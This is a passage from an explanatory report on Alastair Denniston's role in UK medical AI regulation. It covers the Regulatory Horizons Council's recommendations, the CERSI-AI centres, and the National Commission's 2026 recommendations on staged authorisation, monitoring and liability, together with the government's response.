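Liu and colleagues also leave open who should do the work, but they favour a joint effort between the company, which understands the software but has an interest in a good result, and the hospital, which knows its patients but seldom has staff with the right training. This seems sensible, though hospitals would first have to train or hire people for it.

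### Fifteen recommendations to the government

Denniston could influence the rules more directly as a member of the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent expert committee that advises the UK government on how regulation should respond to new technology. Birmingham Health Partners' *Regulation matters* lists him as one of five new members, appointed for an initial two years. The others included Matt Ridley, a writer and businessman, and Joyce Tait, an Edinburgh professor. Denniston wanted regulation to become "dramatically faster" while maintaining or even improving public protection. NIHR's *Prof Alastair Denniston* credits him with the Council's reports on medical devices (2021) and on AI as a medical device (2022).

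The 2022 report made 15 recommendations. The Council wanted little new legislation, with most of the detail in standards and guidance. It also wanted faster access to some products, with more of the evidence gathered once they were in use. Faster access can work only if someone monitors those products closely, and the MHRA needs staff and money to do its share, so the first recommendation was a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA.

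The government replied on 10 March 2025, more than two years later. Generative AI had taken off in the meantime, and the minister, Baroness Merron, asked officials to talk to the Council about a separate review of it. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* gave the impression of a clean sweep. According to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025), however, ministers accepted ten outright and these five only "in principle":

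| What the Council wanted | What the government offered |
|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA | General support for "appropriate funding" |
| Evidence, before a hospital starts using a product, that it is likely to be safe there | Guidance on phased introduction and on-site checks |
| Systems for improving AI products inside a secure NHS data environment | Support, but much of this is outside the MHRA's remit |
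| Contracts that cover monitoring and a "plan B" if a product is withdrawn | Support, but as a matter for purchasing rules |
| A public register of all AI devices, with a plain English summary of what each is for | An existing database that gives the maker and risk class |

On funding, the government pointed to £1 million that the NHS AI Lab had given the MHRA in October 2023 for the AI Airlock. In this pilot, the regulator uses real products to work through the difficulties of regulating AI. The grant is useful, but it pays for one project and does not cover the years of routine monitoring that the Council had in mind.

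Even outright acceptance did not always commit the government to much. It agreed that the MHRA should build its expertise in AI, but "within existing resources". It also agreed that manufacturers should have to show how they had dealt with bias and poor performance in new settings, saying that existing law already covered this and that guidance would follow.

The firmest commitment was on post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a device's performance and any harm it causes once it is in use. Stronger legal duties for manufacturers were due to take effect in June 2025. The wider legal reform grew out of a 2021 MHRA consultation, so the changes were not due to the Council alone.

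### The Birmingham centre and the national one

Denniston leads two centres for regulatory science with similar names. One, the Birmingham Health Partners Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation, opened in May 2020 and belongs to an alliance of local universities and NHS trusts. According to Birmingham Health Partners, Melanie Calvert led it first, while Denniston ran its work on AI. He took over as director in 2024. The centre covers both medicines and devices, and its researchers study trial design, patient-reported outcomes and evidence from routine care.

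CERSI-AI, the UK Centre of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation in AI and Digital Health, is a national project that started in early 2025. The University of Birmingham hosts it, and Denniston is its executive director. Its funding came through Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, in partnership with the MHRA, the MRC and the Office for Life Sciences. According to UKRI's *Developing regulatory science to advance healthcare*, 17 networks received initial funding to develop proposals, and seven then set up centres. The seven shared £6.2 million, up to £1 million each, for about a year's work.

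CERSI-AI was not the only one of the seven to work on AI, as Brunel University of London led another on AI and digital health. University of Birmingham's *New national Centre of Excellence in AI and digital health* lists CERSI-AI's partners:

- the University of York, which works on how to show that clinical AI is safe
- University Hospitals Birmingham and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde
- the companies Hardian Health, Newton's Tree and Romilly Life Sciences
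- the Association of British HealthTech Industries, a trade body

Industry therefore takes part in a centre that helps to shape how industry is regulated. Its involvement is useful because companies know where the rules are unclear and what evidence they can realistically produce. The risk is that speed to market gets more attention than safety. At the launch, Denniston said he wanted the UK to become "the best place for innovators" to develop, test and sell products, to the benefit of patients and healthcare providers. The centre has no power to approve anything, and regulators still make the formal decisions.

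The centre's task was to produce tools, frameworks and guidance. In one small example, CERSI-AI's clinical AI fellow reviewed the NHS's online guide to AI regulation to see whether it made sense to a working clinician.

HDR UK lists Denniston as its AI strategic adviser, a post he shares with Dave Robertson (*Alastair Denniston*). When the MHRA chose him to chair the National Commission in September 2025, he was already leading a national incubator for AI and digital healthcare and a research theme at NIHR Birmingham BRC.

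CERSI-AI's future is uncertain. The UK government's *Centres of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)* (2025) gave early 2026 as the pilot's end date, although an NHS website still listed CERSI-AI as the national centre in July. In September 2026 the MHRA, the MRC and the Office for Life Sciences opened applications for four new centres. Business Quarter's *UK opens £20m regulatory science centre programme* (2026) puts the budget at £20 million over five years, and one of the four themes is AI and data-driven methods. If the centres share the money equally, each will get about £1 million a year, which is close to the pilot's annual rate but lasts much longer.

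Birmingham and Brunel would both be obvious candidates for the AI centre. Despite its headline, Healthcare Today's *MHRA creates four new CERSIs* (2026) shows that the funders were still inviting applications in October, and they had not said whether CERSI-AI would continue.

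## Chairing the National Commission on AI in healthcare (September 2025 to December 2026)

On 26 September 2025 the MHRA announced a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with Denniston as chair. The deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The commission had about a year to advise the MHRA on new rules for medical AI.

The government wanted the NHS to become the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world, and it promised new device rules in its 10 Year Health Plan for England. The existing rules suit products that change little once on sale, whereas AI software may change every few months and work better in one hospital than in another. It was also unclear which products the rules covered. One urgent case was ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. According to recent MHRA guidance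 mentioned in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device.

### Who sat on the Commission

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 core members. They include Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a health policy think tank; Richard Susskind, a lawyer known for his work on AI and the professions; and Barry Stein of Hartford HealthCare, an American hospital group. Another member, Gabriella Spinelli, runs the Brunel centre that won money from the same scheme as Denniston's CERSI-AI.

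The MHRA said in its launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, that experts from Google and Microsoft would take part. None of the 12 members has a listed post at either company. Technology companies gave their views mainly through one of the Commission's four working groups, chaired by Neil Lawrence, a core member who is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge and chief scientist at Trent AI. The Commission's final report has an annex of declarations of interest.

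The MHRA calls the Commission independent. The Commission's members are unpaid, and almost all of them work elsewhere. But the MHRA founded it, chose its chair, provided its secretariat and oversaw its research, according to the Commission's report on that research. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chaired another working group. A non-executive director of the MHRA attended the first meeting, according to the Commission's *Summary minutes* (2025). The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) describes Denniston and Hughes as chairing the Commission "on behalf of the MHRA".

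The Commission was therefore independent in the sense that outside experts gave the advice, but it was not separate from its host, the MHRA. This did not stop it from telling the MHRA that the rules were out of date, but it did put the Commission in a weaker position to judge whether the MHRA was the right body to run the new system. The Commission recommended giving the MHRA more powers.

### "An AI realist"

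In *Professor Alastair Denniston*, a November 2025 article for the MHRA's website, Denniston called AI the "X ray moment" of our time. The comparison is partly a warning, because doctors quickly saw what X-rays could do but took time to learn how to use them without harming people with radiation.

In an interview with Digital Health in February 2026, Denniston described himself as "an AI realist" and said that most people are either enthusiastic about AI or afraid of it. He worried that a health service desperate for solutions would stop assessing products properly. He said AI should face the same questions as any other new technology: whether it is ready and safe, does what the NHS wants, and works for everyone.

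That is why he discourages "AI exceptionalism", or treating AI as a special case. He does think AI needs closer monitoring because of two weaknesses he knows from his research. Software trained on unrepresentative data can spread its bias to every hospital that uses it, and software that outperforms people at first can get worse as the incoming data changes.

He would use AI where a real need overlaps with what the technology can do and what the health system is ready for. He thinks the overlap is currently "fairly modest", and much of the work needed to widen it falls to frontline NHS services.

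His case for speed is more contentious. He argues that delay can harm patients, because they go without a product that could have helped them. Some diagnostic tests in use today are not very accurate, so imperfect software may still be a clear improvement. He says AI probably would not help where the existing test is excellent. He adds that the small companies behind many products may not survive a long wait.

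This is true only if the new product is better than what patients have now, which the regulator is still trying to find out. If the product is worse, each month of early use harms patients. Most of the studies in Denniston's own 2019 review had not tested the software on outside data, and without such tests a regulator in a hurry will not know whether the product helps or harms patients. Similarly, patients benefit from a small company's survival only if its product works.

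He also says, "The better your brakes, the faster you can go." If regulators can detect and stop a failing product quickly, they can let products in sooner. This argument is stronger because it makes speed depend on monitoring, but it works only if the means to detect and stop failures are in place first. Denniston wants to catch warning signs before anyone comes to harm, but monitoring often finds a fault only after the software has made mistakes with real patients.

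The Commission's purpose included making Great Britain "the fastest and safest place" to regulate medical AI, so it is reasonable to worry that speed will come before safety. One medical royal college told the Commission that "Speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety." Denniston does not claim it should be, and in the same interview he warned against thinking that all change is good.

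### What people told the Commission

The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They took part in very different ways, and some of the results are stronger evidence than others.

The call for evidence ran for about six weeks from December 2025 and drew 761 responses, roughly two-thirds of them from individuals. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. This figure is not a measure of British public opinion, because anyone could reply and people with strong views or a commercial interest were more likely to do so.

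Most respondents in every group, including industry, found the rules insufficient on safety and performance, but they often disagreed about whether to tighten or loosen them. When the MHRA asked how the rules affected innovation, 77% of patients and members of the public called them too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards "loose", by 52% to 37%, and hospitals and other providers towards "restrictive", by 48% to 38%.

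The Health Foundation, working with the polling company Ipsos, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Participants heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed what regulation should put first. Accuracy was their top priority, and they saw human oversight as essential. The group was too small to show how common these views are, but the workshops show what people conclude after time to think.

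National Voices, which the MHRA commissioned to reach underserved groups, held online sessions with 26 people: teenagers and young adults, unpaid carers, and people with a learning disability. The participants supported innovation in principle but consistently put safety first. They were more relaxed about administrative tools than about software that influences diagnosis or treatment.

The Commission used nationally representative polling by Ipsos to measure views across the whole population. The call for evidence and both sets of workshops drew fewer than 900 responses and participants in total, so most of the 12,000 presumably answered a survey or poll. The Commission's main finding was that the public supports AI in healthcare if there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when AI is in use. This finding draws on all of the Commission's work with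 the public, so it is more reliable than the 73%.

### Letting software in by stages

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. One of the most important was staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A new product would go into use early, under close supervision, and receive fuller authorisation once there was evidence that it worked.

Suppose a company makes a program that reads OCT scans from opticians and decides who needs urgent hospital treatment for wet macular degeneration, which can quickly destroy central vision.

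1. The company tests the program on stored scans from several hospitals, and the MHRA grants it a limited authorisation.
2. Only a few hospitals may use it, and they must first show that they have suitable staff and systems. A specialist still reads every scan, so the program cannot turn anyone away by itself.
3. In six months it reads 3,000 scans, 150 of them from people with the disease. It catches 141. The specialists spot the other nine, so nobody goes untreated.
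4. The hospitals examine the nine misses. Six came from a site with an older scanner, where the program missed six cases out of 25. Everywhere else it missed three out of 125.
5. The MHRA grants fuller authorisation but excludes the older scanner until the company has fixed the problem. If the misses had been spread across all the sites, it could have kept the restrictions or withdrawn the product.

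The Commission recommended the supervision, the use of well-prepared hospitals and the gathering of further evidence; the other details are invented. The stages expose a fault that the stored scans did not reveal, while a person is still checking. The drawback is that the hospitals save no time during the trial period, because the specialists still read every scan.

### Updates and continuous monitoring

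The company now wants to retrain its program for the older scanner. The Commission found that the current rules make this kind of upkeep difficult, and it wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance. The Commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) covers doing this through a predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the company sets out what it expects to change, how it will test each new version and what standard the version must meet. Once the MHRA has agreed the plan, the company can make updates that keep to it.

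The eye program's plan might allow retraining on scans from the older machine if the new version finds at least 95% of cases on a fixed test set and does no worse on any other scanner. A version that also looked for diabetic eye damage would have a new purpose, so the company would need to apply again.

Commissioners agreed that such plans should include monitoring, and the final report calls for it throughout a product's working life. Monitoring will be harder after full authorisation if the specialists stop reading the scans that the program clears. This would save the hospitals time, but it would also remove the check that caught the nine misses.

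The invented hospitals together see about 25 people with the disease each month. If the program's sensitivity dropped from 94% to 88%, it would miss three of them a month instead of one or two. If specialists reread a tenth of the cleared scans, they would find about one missed case every three months. The hospitals could easily go a year without noticing the change. A much larger group of hospitals that pooled their results would notice sooner.

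The Commission recommended more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance. It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. The call for evidence suggested that some health professionals did not know the scheme covered devices.

### Self-declared devices and fines

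British law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, with Class I the lowest. For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, without an outside check. The Commission found that many AI products reach the market this way, which limits understanding of their risks and benefits. Companies also have an incentive to describe their products in terms that fit Class I.

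The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and how a product may change. Some products that are now self-declared would need more scrutiny before use, while the process for truly low-risk ones would stay light.

ABHI, a health technology trade body and partner in CERSI-AI, told the MHRA that enforcement had been especially hard to see for self-declared products. It argued that without credible enforcement, regulation no longer puts companies on an equal footing. The Commission recommended fines for manufacturers that break the law.

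### Who answers for mistakes

The Commission proposed distinct duties for manufacturers, hospitals, health professionals and regulators. A contract between a company and a hospital would set out which of them controls each risk, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. Hospitals would get tools for judging whether they are ready to use a product, and would share what they learn.

In the eye example, the company might be responsible for an update that failed its own tests, and the hospital for using the program on a scanner that the authorisation excluded. It is harder to assign blame when a doctor follows a wrong answer from the software or overrules a right one. Respondents to the call for evidence were asked about both cases and disagreed about who should be liable. Commissioners had already agreed that uncertainty over liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare,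 according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The Commission wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together so that patients can get redress for poor care, which is worth doing but does not by itself settle who pays.

The public would also be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including any adverse incidents. The MHRA already publishes something similar for medicines. The proposal for devices goes further than the register the Regulatory Horizons Council had wanted, because it includes these incidents. The Commission also wants patients to know when AI is used in their care.

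The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record the commissioners' agreement that regulation should prepare now for AI that may match health professionals in many areas. Denniston had said he wanted the advice to be as specific as was helpful without tying the UK to one moment in a fast-moving field. Staged authorisation and monitoring fit that aim because they could apply to almost any kind of AI, but the MHRA will have to work out what they require in each case.

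### Reactions to the report

The MHRA's press release included nine additional statements from outside bodies, all supportive. Some came from organisations that had helped with the work or stood to gain from it. ABHI had contributed to the technology working group. Haris Shuaib praised the emphasis on continuous monitoring, and he runs Newton's Tree, a CERSI-AI partner whose business includes monitoring AI in NHS hospitals. He said performance can change once a system is in routine use, which is a good reason to monitor it even if his company would benefit.

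Dixon, a member of the Commission, raised the most important reservation. "The real test", Dixon said, would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce AI safely and monitor it on the scale now needed. Specialists who reread scans have less time for patients, and a hospital without spare staff may skip the checks on which early authorisation depends. The MHRA also needs people to act on the results, and in 2025 the government had offered only general support for its "appropriate funding". The Cambridge University group ai@cam made a similar point in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), describing the next task as building institutions able to monitor AI and learn from its use.

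People who answered the call for evidence had earlier been blunter in their criticism. One member of the public feared that companies would put being first ahead of patients' interests. Another objected to private companies profiting from NHS data without a fair return. Some respondents questioned whether AI was appropriate in certain settings at all. Denniston and Hughes therefore simplify a little when they write, in the foreword to the final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), that the debate they heard was about how to use AI in healthcare, not whether to use it.

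### The government accepts all 44 recommendations

The government accepted every recommendation on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the report came out, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Regulatory Horizons Council had waited more than two years for a reply to its 2022 report. Much of the difference is probably because the MHRA had worked alongside the Commission from the start and then led the government's response.

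The government has accepted the Commission's recommendations, but much is still undecided. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation. The MHRA promised to issue draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it plans to consult on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them. A full plan, with a timetable and a responsible body for each of the 44 recommendations, is due by spring 2027.

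The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator try out the rules on real products under supervision. According to the UK government, the Airlock began in spring 2024. Its pilot ended before the Commission began, and the second phase ran alongside the Commission and contributed to its evidence.

Phase 3 will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing AI devices safely throughout their working lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). If participants record how much staff time monitoring takes, they could start to answer Dixon's question about whether the NHS can do this monitoring.
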